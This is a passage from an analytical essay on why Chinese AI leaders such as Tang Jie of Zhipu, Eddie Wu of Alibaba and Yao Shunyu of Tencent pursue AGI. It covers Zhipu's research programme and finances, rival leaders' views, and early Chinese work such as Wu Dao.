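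The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 notes in *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) that Google's *From AGI to ASI* had already posed the test a month before Tang's letter, asking whether an AI with all the information of Einstein's time could derive general relativity by itself. In that form the test is hard to carry out because today's training text already covers relativity. Researchers would have to train a model only on older documents, or wait for a new discovery of similar importance.

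Tang names three peaks that stand between current models and AGI.

In May, Tang had called the ability to carry out long tasks the most likely breakthrough of the year. He compared current models to a well-informed consultant who answers questions, and future ones to an employee who takes a goal and works on it for hours or weeks. His example in the letter is designing a new cancer drug, which the model would break into thousands of smaller tasks, learning and remembering as it goes.

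A simple calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The probability of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.99, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps about 0.004 percent of the time. The model therefore has to detect and correct its own mistakes to complete long tasks reliably.

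**Autonomous agent systems** would consist of many specialised agents that plan, write code, check each other's work and divide up computing power without a person directing them. Tang calls the agents "digital employees". In 2025 he was still talking about one-person companies, in which a human directs many AI systems.

Tang's goals include self-evolution. Because good human data is running out, he wants models to create new knowledge by competing against each other, as Go programs do. He also wants to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure environment, so that the speed of human engineers no longer limits its progress. Liang and Yang both described similar ideas before he did.

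Tang sees a path beyond these peaks to machine consciousness and ASI. He gives no strong reason to expect consciousness. A system might carry out long tasks, cooperate and train itself without experiencing anything. But Zhang's five levels also end in consciousness, so the idea is part of Zhipu's general picture of AGI.

### Research before short-term revenue

The practical part of the letter is a two-year programme called Touch High (摸高, literally "reach up high"), which puts resources into the three peaks and a fourth area, safety. National Business Daily quotes Tang's promise that the company will not pursue 短期的应用变现 ("short-term monetisation of applications") and will aim directly at AGI's next high ground.

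Tang gives a commercial argument for this. He writes that real business opportunities come from raising the upper limit of intelligence and never from adjusting products, so whoever raises that limit by an inch can redefine what every industry can do. He had an example in Zhipu's recent history. He had concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that the search for better chatbots was largely over, and in 2025 the company concentrated on reasoning and code.

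That work was both research and product development. After the release of GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users reported that it couldn't program a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. Tang's team collected many programming environments and trained the model in them, rewarding it when its code passed a check. This training also made Zhipu's models more attractive to paying programmers.

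Critics also doubted the letter because of its timing. Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, reports that Zhipu set out to raise HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares. It announced the sale on 9 July, two days before the letter. The technology outlet 听筒Tech, in *合围智谱* (2026), sees a contradiction in Zhipu telling investors that the money was partly for large-scale commercialisation and then telling its staff not to chase short-term revenue.

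The two statements are easier to reconcile than the critics suggest, because Tang gave up quick money from applications, while Zhipu earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models. But this also makes the promise less of a sacrifice. Better models help Zhipu's main business, so a manager with purely commercial aims could have agreed with most of the letter.

Zhipu needed the money in any case. 张 (2026), *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索*, calculates that by the end of June the company had spent more than 93 percent of the net proceeds of its January listing. The annual figures below come from 孙 (2026), *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿*, and the 2026 figures come from the company's half-year results.

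| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125 | 788 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,956 |
| 2025 | 724 | 4,698 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,072 |

Zhipu plans to spend the roughly 27 billion yuan from the share sale within 18 months, by the end of 2027. That is about four times its rate of research spending in the first half of 2026, although some of the money will go to computing infrastructure and expansion. In his letter, Tang was therefore also telling new shareholders what they were paying for.

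The company's customers had changed too. Li told AI Proem that early models could do little more than customer service and data processing, which suited state-owned enterprises. Large state-owned companies usually want the software on their own machines. According to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), such installations brought in 84.8 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 13.5 percent a year later. Charges for using Zhipu's models online made up the rest. By the time Tang wrote his letter, Zhipu depended much less on the contracts state customers prefer and much more on programmers, who can quickly switch to a better model.

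### What Zhipu has done since

On a call about the half-year results on 31 August, Tang and Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, explained how they were carrying out the plan. National Business Daily's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026) describes the call in detail. Analysts had noticed that GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all use the same base model, which has about 745 billion parameters and finished training in January. They asked whether Zhipu could still do anything except post-training, the stage that teaches an existing model to reason, follow instructions and use tools.

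Tang replied that this was deliberate. Chinese developers generally train on 30 to 50 trillion tokens, he said, and with that much data and limited computing power, a bigger base model brings little improvement. Zhipu therefore spent more on long programming tasks and reinforcement learning. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 completed over 50 percent more tasks than GLM-5.2 on the company's own test of real programming work. Liu accepted that post-training would eventually reach its limit, and said the company was already working on the next base model.

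Zhipu has also begun testing self-training. Its models generate data by playing against themselves, other models grade the results, and the company trains on what passes. Outside mathematics and code, the grading models may make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Tang named self-evolution as one direction for a future GLM-6.0 and said the hardest part was getting a model to decide on its own when to stop and when to correct itself. Zhipu said it was still moving from coding to agents, and self-evolving AI was the last stage on its list.

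GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November. According to *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026), it is Zhipu's first flagship with a looped transformer, which sends the model's internal representation through the same layers several times. A model that uses its *L* layers *k* times performs *kL* layers of computation but stores only *L*. Zhipu says this gives GLM-5.4 the intelligence of a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. In January, Tang had promised new designs as well as more scaling, and the looped transformer is a clear example of a new design.

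Zhipu has not had to give up much revenue to do any of this. Huxiu reports that its annualised revenue from online model use rose from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in late August, the latter figure being August's sales multiplied by twelve. It had raised its prices by 83 percent earlier in the year. But it spent 2.2 times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, and its loss, excluding items such as share awards, grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan.

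Investors have become much less patient than the plan requires. Zhipu's shares had risen from HK$116.20 at the listing to a peak of HK$2,980 in June, and stood at HK$1,640 when the letter appeared. They fell 28.5 percent on 17 July, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model for the same customers. By 20 November they were at HK$323.60, according to National Business Daily, 89 percent below the peak and about a fifth of what investors had paid in the July share sale. They rose 20 percent on the morning of 4 December, according to the same newspaper's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), but this recovered only a small part of the loss.

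The fall could affect the research directly. Zhipu's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), a monthly return to the stock exchange, lists 20.14 billion yuan of bonds that come due in 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, but doing so at November's price would lose them nearly two-thirds of their money. Unless the shares recover, Zhipu will have to repay or refinance the bonds in the middle of the two years Tang set aside for research.

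## Other Chinese AI leaders who share or reject the aim

Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Yan Junjie of MiniMax have also taken up the aim of building AGI. Robin Li of the search company Baidu has doubted that AGI is near, and Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI has retreated from the kind of research AGI would need. How widely the aim is shared matters because Liang, Yang, Tang and Zhang may only be repeating what most of their industry says. If only some leaders share the aim, what they have in common may help explain it.

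### Eddie Wu and Alibaba

Wu is an executive rather than a researcher. He is one of Alibaba's eighteen founders and ran its advertising platform from 2004 to 2011. At Alibaba's 2024 Apsara conference, he spoke of AI "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one", according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). This was ambitious but not yet a promise to build AGI.

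Wu made that promise on an earnings call on 20 February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. In his prepared remarks (Alibaba, 2025), he announced three kinds of AI spending but didn't mention AGI. He brought it up only when a Citigroup analyst asked how the spending would affect cloud revenue and profit margins. According to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, he replied through an interpreter that Alibaba's "first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI". ChinaTalk gives the phrase as "ultimate goal", which could mean something much further away.

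Wu gave two reasons. He said every current use of AI exists because models became more intelligent, so more intelligent models should create more uses. He also cited the size of the market, saying that wages for mental and physical work make up about half of global GDP, so AI that met his standard of 80 percent of human capabilities could influence or even replace half of the world economy.

Wu's estimate is generous. If wages make up half of GDP and AI took over 80 percent of all paid work, the wages it replaced would equal 40 percent of GDP, but competition would probably push the price of AI's work far below that. Wu also counted physical labour, which AI can't do without robots.

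Later in the call, another analyst asked whether DeepSeek's free models had moved the profits from models to computing power. Wu answered that both open and closed models need a cloud to run on, and that if AI is the new electricity, Alibaba's cloud is the power grid. So Alibaba would profit from AGI even if another company built it, and Wu was explaining to investors why they should accept the largest capital spending in the company's history. Wu's statement is therefore much weaker evidence of personal conviction than Liang's. Fortune (2025) reports that Alibaba's shares rose as much as 11 percent that day, mainly on good results but perhaps also because of the AI plans.

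Alibaba announced a three-year plan to invest 380 billion yuan, about as much as the 378.5 billion in net cash it held at the time. *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026) reports that the company had invested 190 billion, half the total, by the end of June 2026, a little under halfway through the plan.

### Wu's path to superintelligence

Wu went much further at the Apsara conference of September 2025, where he called AGI inevitable and said it was only a beginning. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) translates the speech, in which he divides the path to ASI into three stages:

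1. AI learns from humans, using the knowledge they have put into text.
2. AI assists humans by using tools and writing its own code. Wu thought the world had reached this stage.
3. AI surpasses humans by improving itself.

Wu said AI needs raw data from the physical world for the third stage. He argued that it has advanced fastest in mathematics, code and writing because people created those fields and recorded them in text, while in other fields it gets only summaries. For example, a car company plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, and Wu thought an AI with all the underlying data could design a far better car. But data from existing cars shows how people use what they already own, and may not help much in predicting whether they would buy something new.

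According to Wu, AI also has to learn by itself, by building its own training systems and adjusting its parameters after every interaction. He thus combined continual learning and self-improvement, which Liang later treated as separate steps. Unlike Liang, he thought AI needed contact with the physical world before it could surpass people.

He used the terms loosely. In February his standard for AGI was 80 percent of human capabilities, but in September it was taking over 80 percent of people's routine work, which is a lower standard. In November, at a conference in Wuzhen, he named the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, according to zhangxinyue (2025). If he still thought the world had already reached the middle stage, then in nine months he had gone from treating AGI as a goal to treating it as already achieved.

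*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) describes Wu's September speech as the first in which a major Chinese technology company seriously preached superintelligence. Big Chinese companies had avoided grand visions since 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant after a speech by Jack Ma. afraw thinks DeepSeek's success helped end that caution, and finds that Wu borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley. The borrowing is easy to see in his references to the singularity, a self-improving machine and "super scientists" who cure diseases. But he could have had commercial reasons for using this language.

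A year later, Wu now called recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, prepares the data and judges the results, the path to superintelligence, 李 (2026) reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did this for more than a month without human involvement. It completed 33 rounds, and its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba credits the rise to self-improvement together with other post-training, so it isn't clear how much came from self-improvement alone. Liang uses the term for a model building its successor, which Qwen3.8-Max did not do.

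Wu's vision closely follows Alibaba's business, as the same conference showed. In the company's press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), he estimates that machines do less than 3 percent as much thinking as humans and imagines them doing 1,000 times as much as humans. That would be an increase of more than 30,000 times (1,000 ÷ 0.03). He used this growth to justify a target of over 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. In the same release, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, talked about moving from technological breakthroughs to "value creation", which is how large Chinese companies usually talk about AI.

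### Yao Shunyu at Tencent

Yao has the most direct connection to OpenAI of anyone in the comparison. Born in 1998, he studied in Tsinghua's Yao Class, an elite computer science programme, and then at Princeton. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on agents there, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026). Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

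On 5 June 2026, Yao told a Tencent conference in Beijing that the most important thing in the next phase of AI was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) contains a machine translation of the whole conversation. In CNBC's own translation, which NDTV quotes, Yao calls this "my personal goal". Both translations use "AGI", so the term is probably his. But he did not say it was Tencent's goal, and the executive interviewing him, Dowson Tong, talked mostly about products and customers.

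Yao wanted the organisation to balance solid model training, useful products, and exploration of new research ideas. He thought China did too little exploration. He had made the same complaint at AGI-Next in January, saying that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. According to ChinaTalk, he said they can work out how to do something within months once somebody has shown it is possible, but few will take on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. Liang, who had not worked in an American laboratory, had said much the same about originality in 2024.

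Yao traces his ambition to 2019, five years before he joined OpenAI. Most people then saw GPT-2 as a program that continued a text, often badly. Yao said he thought a machine that predicted the next word could eventually automate everything in the world. As a doctoral student he created ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. He recalled the night in July 2022 when a model first answered a question for him by consulting Wikipedia over several steps. The research supports his account of an early interest in agents, but he was still building on OpenAI's ideas, since GPT-2 was an OpenAI model.

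Yao has been practical at Tencent. Before his team had finished its own base model, he sent its strongest post-training researchers to improve Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, because he thought keeping its users was critical for later work. Many of his engineers didn't understand the decision. A manager who cared only about products would have done the same, so the decision isn't evidence of an AGI mission, although Yao argued that the trust it created made later research easier.

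He also rejected the Silicon Valley view that AI will take everyone's job within a year or two. He called AI a "long-term game" and compared the present to the 1970s, when the personal computer had just appeared. He may well believe this, but it also suited his employer. Yicai's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* presents the remark as an answer to critics who say Tencent has been slow.

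Yao and Wu both think better models alone won't be enough, and each identifies something missing that his company can supply. Yao says it is context, such as knowing what a user is doing, and he said Tencent had a massive advantage there. Wu says it is raw data from the physical world and the computing power to process it.

### Yan Junjie's Long March

There is much less evidence about Yan. He worked at the computer vision company SenseTime before founding MiniMax in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. By early 2025 he had compared the road to AGI to the Long March, according to ChinaTalk, which quotes only that comparison. The Long March was the Chinese Communists' retreat of 1934 and 1935. Most who set out did not reach the end, and the survivors later won the civil war. The comparison suggests that Yan expected the work to be long and hard. Any official would also recognise it as patriotic, but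 it doesn't show what he thinks AGI is.

MiniMax makes video and speech models as well as language models. This fits a belief that general intelligence needs sight and sound, but it also fits a plan to sell as many kinds of AI as possible. Liang saw no link between video generation and intelligence. DeepSeek's position on media other than text may have changed since he spoke to investors. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the company as moving towards multimodality because it believes AGI requires it.

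Like Zhipu, MiniMax now depends on the stock market. According to The Decoder, the two companies together raised over $1 billion in Hong Kong in January 2026, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading.

### Robin Li and Kai-Fu Lee

Li is the clearest doubter. In 2024, when Elon Musk was forecasting AGI for 2026, Li predicted that it would not arrive until at least 2034. The prediction appears in a June 2026 CNBC report, which Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reproduces. ChinaTalk quotes Li as saying that the most powerful AI is "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knows how to reach it.

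Li's view is closer to the believers' than it sounds. In 2024, Liang's longest estimate for AGI was also 2034, and he later agreed that an essential part, continual learning, was still missing. But Liang saw the uncertainty as a reason to organise a company around research, while Li saw it as a reason not to expect AGI soon.

The evidence on Lee, by contrast, is about his company's conduct. ChinaTalk notes that 01.AI had backed away from foundation models by early 2025. This shows that 01.AI was unwilling or unable to keep paying for the research, but not that Lee rejected the aim. Training such models is expensive, and even if a founder hasn't changed his mind about whether AGI is possible, his start-up can run short of money or conclude that larger rivals will win.

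### Who states the aim, and when

| Leader | Background | Main source of money | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | SenseTime | Investors, then a stock market listing | Long March comparison, by early 2025 |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Co-founder of Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing | AGI as the "first and foremost goal", February 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Tsinghua, Princeton, OpenAI | Tencent's existing businesses | Call for an AGI organisation, June 2026 |
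| Robin Li, Baidu | Peking University, University at Buffalo | Search advertising and other Baidu businesses | No AGI before 2034, said in 2024 |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Carnegie Mellon, Apple, Microsoft, Google | Investors | Company's retreat from foundation models, by early 2025 |

CNBC attributes the aim to researchers who return from Silicon Valley with the American vision of AGI. Yao fits this explanation well and Yang fits it partly. But Li and Lee also studied and worked in the United States, and they don't share the aim. Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, as Yang did three decades later. Liang and Wu made their careers in China and still adopted the aim. Time in America may make a founder more likely to adopt it, but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

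Training large models doesn't explain the aim either, since Baidu trains its own and Li was still sceptical.

The start-up founders described AGI as the reason their companies exist, while the leaders at Alibaba and Tencent added the aim to businesses that already made money from something else. Liang and Yang stated the aim before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and Wu and Yao did so afterwards. This timing suggests that DeepSeek's success made it respectable for large companies to talk about AGI, though that success can't explain why Liang and Yang did so earlier.

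Outside observers disagree about how common the aim is. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, finds that Chinese companies talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. Chan has the opposite impression. Both can be right if many company leaders use "AGI" to mean something modest. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", which matches Zhang's average-human standard and Wu's 80 percent threshold. Tang's test is far more demanding, which is unusual even among leaders who believe in AGI.

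This evidence comes from nine people at eight companies, and they aren't independent cases. Tang taught Yang, Tang and Zhang run the same company, and Yao studied at the university where Tang teaches. They also aren't a random sample, because journalists quote leaders who say something striking about AGI, for or against, and can't quote those who never mention it. The aim therefore probably looks more common among Chinese AI leaders than it is.

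## Chinese AI research before ChatGPT as the source of the aim

Tang taught Yang at Tsinghua and founded Zhipu with colleagues from the university. Other researchers in Beijing were interested in general intelligence long before ChatGPT, so both men could have got the aim of building AGI from people around them rather than from OpenAI.

### The early researchers

Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, began earliest. Qian credits him with pioneering embodied AI in China in the 1980s. Embodied AI learns by acting in the world through a body, usually a robot. Zhang thinks most AI research goes wrong by treating thought as separate from the body and its surroundings. He now describes three stages on the way to AGI, in which language models interact with people, then agents with a virtual world, and finally robots with the physical world. He must have added at least the first stage recently,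 because no language model of the 1980s could hold a conversation. His early work shows a long interest in how intelligence works, but it doesn't show that he was already planning for AGI.

The English term had reached Beijing by 2013, when Peking University hosted the sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. The conference was the main annual meeting of a small international group that used the term before it became fashionable. Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013) write in *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* that it was the first in the series to be held in Asia, and that a major reason was to promote AGI research in eastern countries. The same year, fifty students from many countries attended a free two-week summer school on AGI in Beijing, according to IIIM, a research institute in Iceland.

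So people in Beijing could hear about AGI nine years before ChatGPT, but largely from visitors. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher, chaired the conference series, and Pei Wang, who taught at Temple University in Philadelphia, chaired the Beijing meeting. In *Preliminary Call for Papers*, they expected to meet Chinese researchers who had had little contact with "the Western AGI community". Tang was teaching at Tsinghua at the time, and Yang was studying there, but neither mentions the conference when he explains where his interest came from.

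A few years later there was much more Chinese research of this kind. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of them published before ChatGPT. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with what it calls "AGI precursor technologies", and Beijing produced more of these papers than anywhere else in China. The label is broad, since someone can study reasoning or learning without wanting to build AGI.

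### Song-Chun Zhu and the critics of language models

Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) dates from September 2020. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) count it among the leading members of one of China's two largest state-funded groups working on AGI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the other. In May 2021 the academy's Institute of Automation, together with Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan, announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city. The platform's immediate purpose was to bring AI into local industry, so the modest meaning of *tongyong* fits it at least as well as AGI does.

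Zhu's goal is more ambitious, but he doesn't expect large language models to reach it. He calls their approach "big data, small task" because they learn only to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. He wants the reverse, 小数据，大任务 ("small data, big tasks"), in which an AI explores a real or simulated environment and learns from few examples. BIGAI's test for general AI covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as whether the system keeps to a set of built-in values.

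*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him comparing China's language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. It includes similar doubts from many senior Chinese scientists. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation is building a general AI from spiking neural networks, whose units signal at particular moments, as brain cells do. He thinks only a system that mirrors the brain's structure can produce AI that is truly meaningful and beneficial to humans. Huang Tiejun, a former director of BAAI, wants to combine language models with embodied and brain-inspired AI. Xu Bo, who directs the Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming suggest replacing backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, with learning rules closer to those of living brains.

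Tang is also on the list. He thinks scaling still has a long way to go but does not guarantee general AI. He also argues that AI needs to be "embodied in the world" to reach human level, and that studying the brain may help. Among these critics, Zhu considers language models a dead end, while Tang, Huang and several others want to add something to them.

CSET also looked for these doubts in published research, but that part of its evidence is weaker. It found 78 papers from 2021 or later by searching for general AI together with language models, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 of the remaining 63. Some of the 24 propose alternatives. Others try to make language models work better, including a 2021 paper by Zou Xu, Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie on controlling the text the models generate. Such work is little evidence that the researchers want to abandon language models.

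Many of the critics' public statements also came after ChatGPT, and some responded to it, but they are still useful for judging where the founders' aims came from. If Liang and Yang had learned to want AGI from this community, they would probably have picked up some of its interest in bodies and brains. But Liang puts robots last on his roadmap, and Yang starts from scaling.

Zhu's institute also could not have given Tang the aim, because it opened when Zhipu was a year old and Tang had already settled on large models. Its influence is more likely to show up in younger people. By June 2023, more than 100 undergraduates had joined Peking University's special class in general AI, according to a student profile from the university's Yuanpei College.

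### Wu Dao

Wu Dao (悟道, roughly "awakening to the Way"), a family of large models from BAAI, was the Chinese project with the closest links to the companies. BAAI was founded in November 2018, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*. Much of its money came from the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government. Tang, its academic vice president, led Wu Dao and a team of more than 100 scientists from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere.

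BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021. It consisted of four models, which Synced's *China’s GPT-3?* (2021) describes:

| Model | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan | 2.6 billion | Understanding and producing language, mainly Chinese and English |
| Wen Lan | 1 billion | Connecting pictures with text, after training on 50 million pairs |
| Wen Hui | 11.3 billion | Studying basic problems of general AI "from a cognitive perspective" |
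| Wen Su | Not stated | Predicting the structure of large biological molecules |

Wen Hui is the clearest sign that general AI was part of BAAI's plan. BAAI wanted to give it better logic and reasoning, and even abilities based on consciousness. Its actual abilities were more ordinary, such as writing poems, drawing pictures and searching text.

Wu Dao 2.0 followed in June with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. This comparison exaggerates Wu Dao's advantage because GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, while Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, a model with many sub-networks of which only a few work on any one token. If a model used two of 100 equally sized experts, for example, 98 percent of its expert parameters would be idle for each token. Tang said his team had not tested Wu Dao against GPT-3 because they couldn't get access to OpenAI's model.

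### What BAAI's leaders said in 2021

BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, connected the June launch with AGI. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion*, quotes him in English: "The way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer." In Hua's (2021) report on the same event for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, Zhang calls large models and computing power 一条可行路径 ("a feasible path") to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Chinese wording is more cautious because it leaves room for other paths and for the weaker meaning of *tongyong*.

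Huang, who then ran the academy, was already saying that big models alone would not produce AGI. Du reports that BAAI planned two more models, Tiandao for physics and Tianyan for the life sciences, and wanted to merge them with Wu Dao eventually. So at least one of the critics had these doubts before ChatGPT, at the institute that was building China's largest language model and had Zhu on its board.

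Tang's statement at the launch matters most for Zhipu. Hua reports that Tang wanted Wu Dao to let machines "像人一样思考" ("think like humans") and to reach cognitive abilities beyond the Turing test. The quoted phrase is almost word for word Zhipu's slogan, which Tang linked in his 2026 letter to 2021 and 2022. He was right about 2021, since he was using these words in public almost a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

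Tang said more in English on the podcast Eye on AI. The host, Craig Smith, released the conversation in January 2022, and *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (Smith, 2022) gives the transcript. They must have recorded it in 2021, because Tang calls 2018 "three years ago". He lists general AI among his research interests and says he is "quite sure" that machines will do better than people at most cognitive tasks within 10 to 20 years. He expects them to be conscious after 50 years.

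Doing better than people at most cognitive tasks is close to the usual definition of AGI, so Tang expected AGI before ChatGPT, whatever he meant by the Chinese phrase. His forecast was not quite an aim, but he also said that his team's final goal was a model that could do something "beyond the Turing test".

### What came before GPT-3

The podcast also gives dates for the project, and these count against a purely Chinese origin. Tang told Smith that he had the idea of training a model on all the world's data in 2018, but that the project officially began in September or October 2020. GPT-3 had come out that May. He described three stages of work, in which his team would first "follow GPT-3" and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, then build something comparable with OpenAI's work, and finally, he hoped, build the best. He added that Chinese researchers were still learning from experts in the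 United States and Europe.

The idea may well date from 2018, but Tang was recalling it three years later. Google released BERT and OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018, so even an idea from that year could have been a response to American work.

Better evidence comes from 2019, when Tang's laboratory published a question-answering system based on a psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, logical one (System 2). Tang's 2023 lecture slides, *大模型时代的认知智能*, use the example of a question about who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. The part of the program corresponding to System 1 reads about the café, picks out films made there, then reads about each film and its director. The part corresponding to System 2 reasons over the resulting network of facts. It chooses Todd Phillips, the director of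 *Old School*, over the director of *Gone in 60 Seconds*, which came out in a different year.

This fits what Tang remembers of 2019. But the system answered only one kind of question, and researchers can borrow from psychology without planning to build AGI.

The slides also contain a diagram that Tang labels as a five-year plan begun in 2019. It includes GLM-130B and ChatGLM, neither of which existed then, so he must have drawn or revised it later, and it can't show what he was planning in 2019.

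### From Wu Dao to Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu was involved in Wu Dao from early on. In March 2021 it was among the companies discussing uses for the first models, and it helped create Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" based on Wu Dao who enrolled at Tsinghua that June. *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, a Tsinghua University article from the time of Wu Dao 2.0, says that Tang and his team started the company to develop uses for such models, for example cutting paperwork, captioning videos and writing press releases.

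That is far from AGI, and it fits poorly with Zhang Peng's claim that AGI was Zhipu's goal from its first day. The university magazine feature might have left out the founders' larger hopes, but it is one of the few descriptions of the company's purpose from before ChatGPT. It suggests that in 2021 Tang's ambitions for human-like AI belonged more to his research than to his business.

Yang worked on two parts of Wen Hui. He co-wrote the paper on GLM, the design that Zhipu's models are still named after, and the 2021 paper on controlling what a language model writes with a method called inverse prompting. A model usually picks the text *x* that is most likely to follow a prompt *c*, the one with the highest P(*x* | *c*). This can produce fluent text that drifts off the subject. Inverse prompting also measures how likely the model is to guess the prompt from the text, P(*c* | *x*), and favors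 texts for which both probabilities are high, so a poem that could be about anything scores badly.

By then Yang had finished his American doctorate and worked at Google. He gained experience with large models and stayed in touch with Tang through Wu Dao, but he had been interested in language models before that. Neither paper is evidence that he wanted AGI.

Wu Dao also had links to the big technology companies. Tang's publication list includes a paper with Alibaba researchers on M6, Alibaba's large model. When ChatGPT made investors and executives want such models, many of the people who knew how to build them had worked together in 2020 and 2021.

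### DeepSeek's local staff

No known evidence connects Liang with Wu Dao or the AGI conferences. He studied AI in the electrical engineering department of Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, and unlike many founders of Chinese quantitative funds he had no overseas background. In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said that nobody on the team behind V2 had come back from abroad. He said most were new graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, or people who had graduated only a few years earlier. He accepted that the world's 50 best researchers might not be in China, but thought "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves".

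Chinese universities had thus taught DeepSeek's staff well enough to redesign part of the transformer. This is strong evidence that a company could pursue AGI without researchers trained in America. It is weaker evidence of where the wish to pursue AGI came from, because people who study in Hangzhou read the same papers as people who study in California, including the Google paper that introduced the transformer.

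Liang also described the culture around him as an obstacle. He said that when ChatGPT appeared, the Chinese technology community lacked confidence in frontier innovation, and that everyone from investors to big companies thought the gap was too large and turned to applications instead. He remembered a similar attitude from his childhood in a small Guangdong city in the 1990s, when making money was easy. His father taught primary school, and many parents told the family that studying was useless.

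If this is right, Liang took up AGI despite the people around him. But he was talking mainly about companies and investors, and Tang's laboratory was an exception to what he described. He also had a reason to make DeepSeek look unusual.

### Ambition, method and people

These people are hard to classify as "Chinese" or "Western". Zhu has done more than anyone to promote a Chinese alternative to language models, but he spent much of his career as a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Hannas and colleagues report that he received many American grants there, including some from defence agencies. Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Liang, who has no foreign training, chose the method that American companies had made successful.

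Chinese research explains little about that method. All three companies built on the transformer and on evidence from abroad that scaling works, while the most distinctive Chinese ideas about general intelligence focused on robots and brains. Chinese researchers improved the method through GLM and later DeepSeek's attention design, but after researchers abroad had made the main choice.

Chinese AI research before ChatGPT explains where the people came from much better than it explains their aim. Zhipu's founders and first large models came from Tang's laboratory and Wu Dao, and Yang got part of his training there. DeepSeek recruited from a wider group of good universities. Without them, founders who wanted AGI in 2023 would have had to hire most of their researchers from abroad.

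Tang's is the only case with good evidence that Chinese research before ChatGPT also explains the ambition. He was trying to copy features of human thought in 2019, and by 2021 he expected machines to overtake people at most cognitive tasks and eventually become conscious. His interest in machine consciousness is especially strong evidence, because it lasted from the podcast to his 2026 letter and was not part of OpenAI's stated mission. Tang seems to have learned from GPT-3 how to pursue an ambition he already had in a vaguer form. Yang may have absorbed some of Tang's ambition as his student, but he has never said so, and he credits Google with his ideas about scale.

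## OpenAI as the model for the founders' missions

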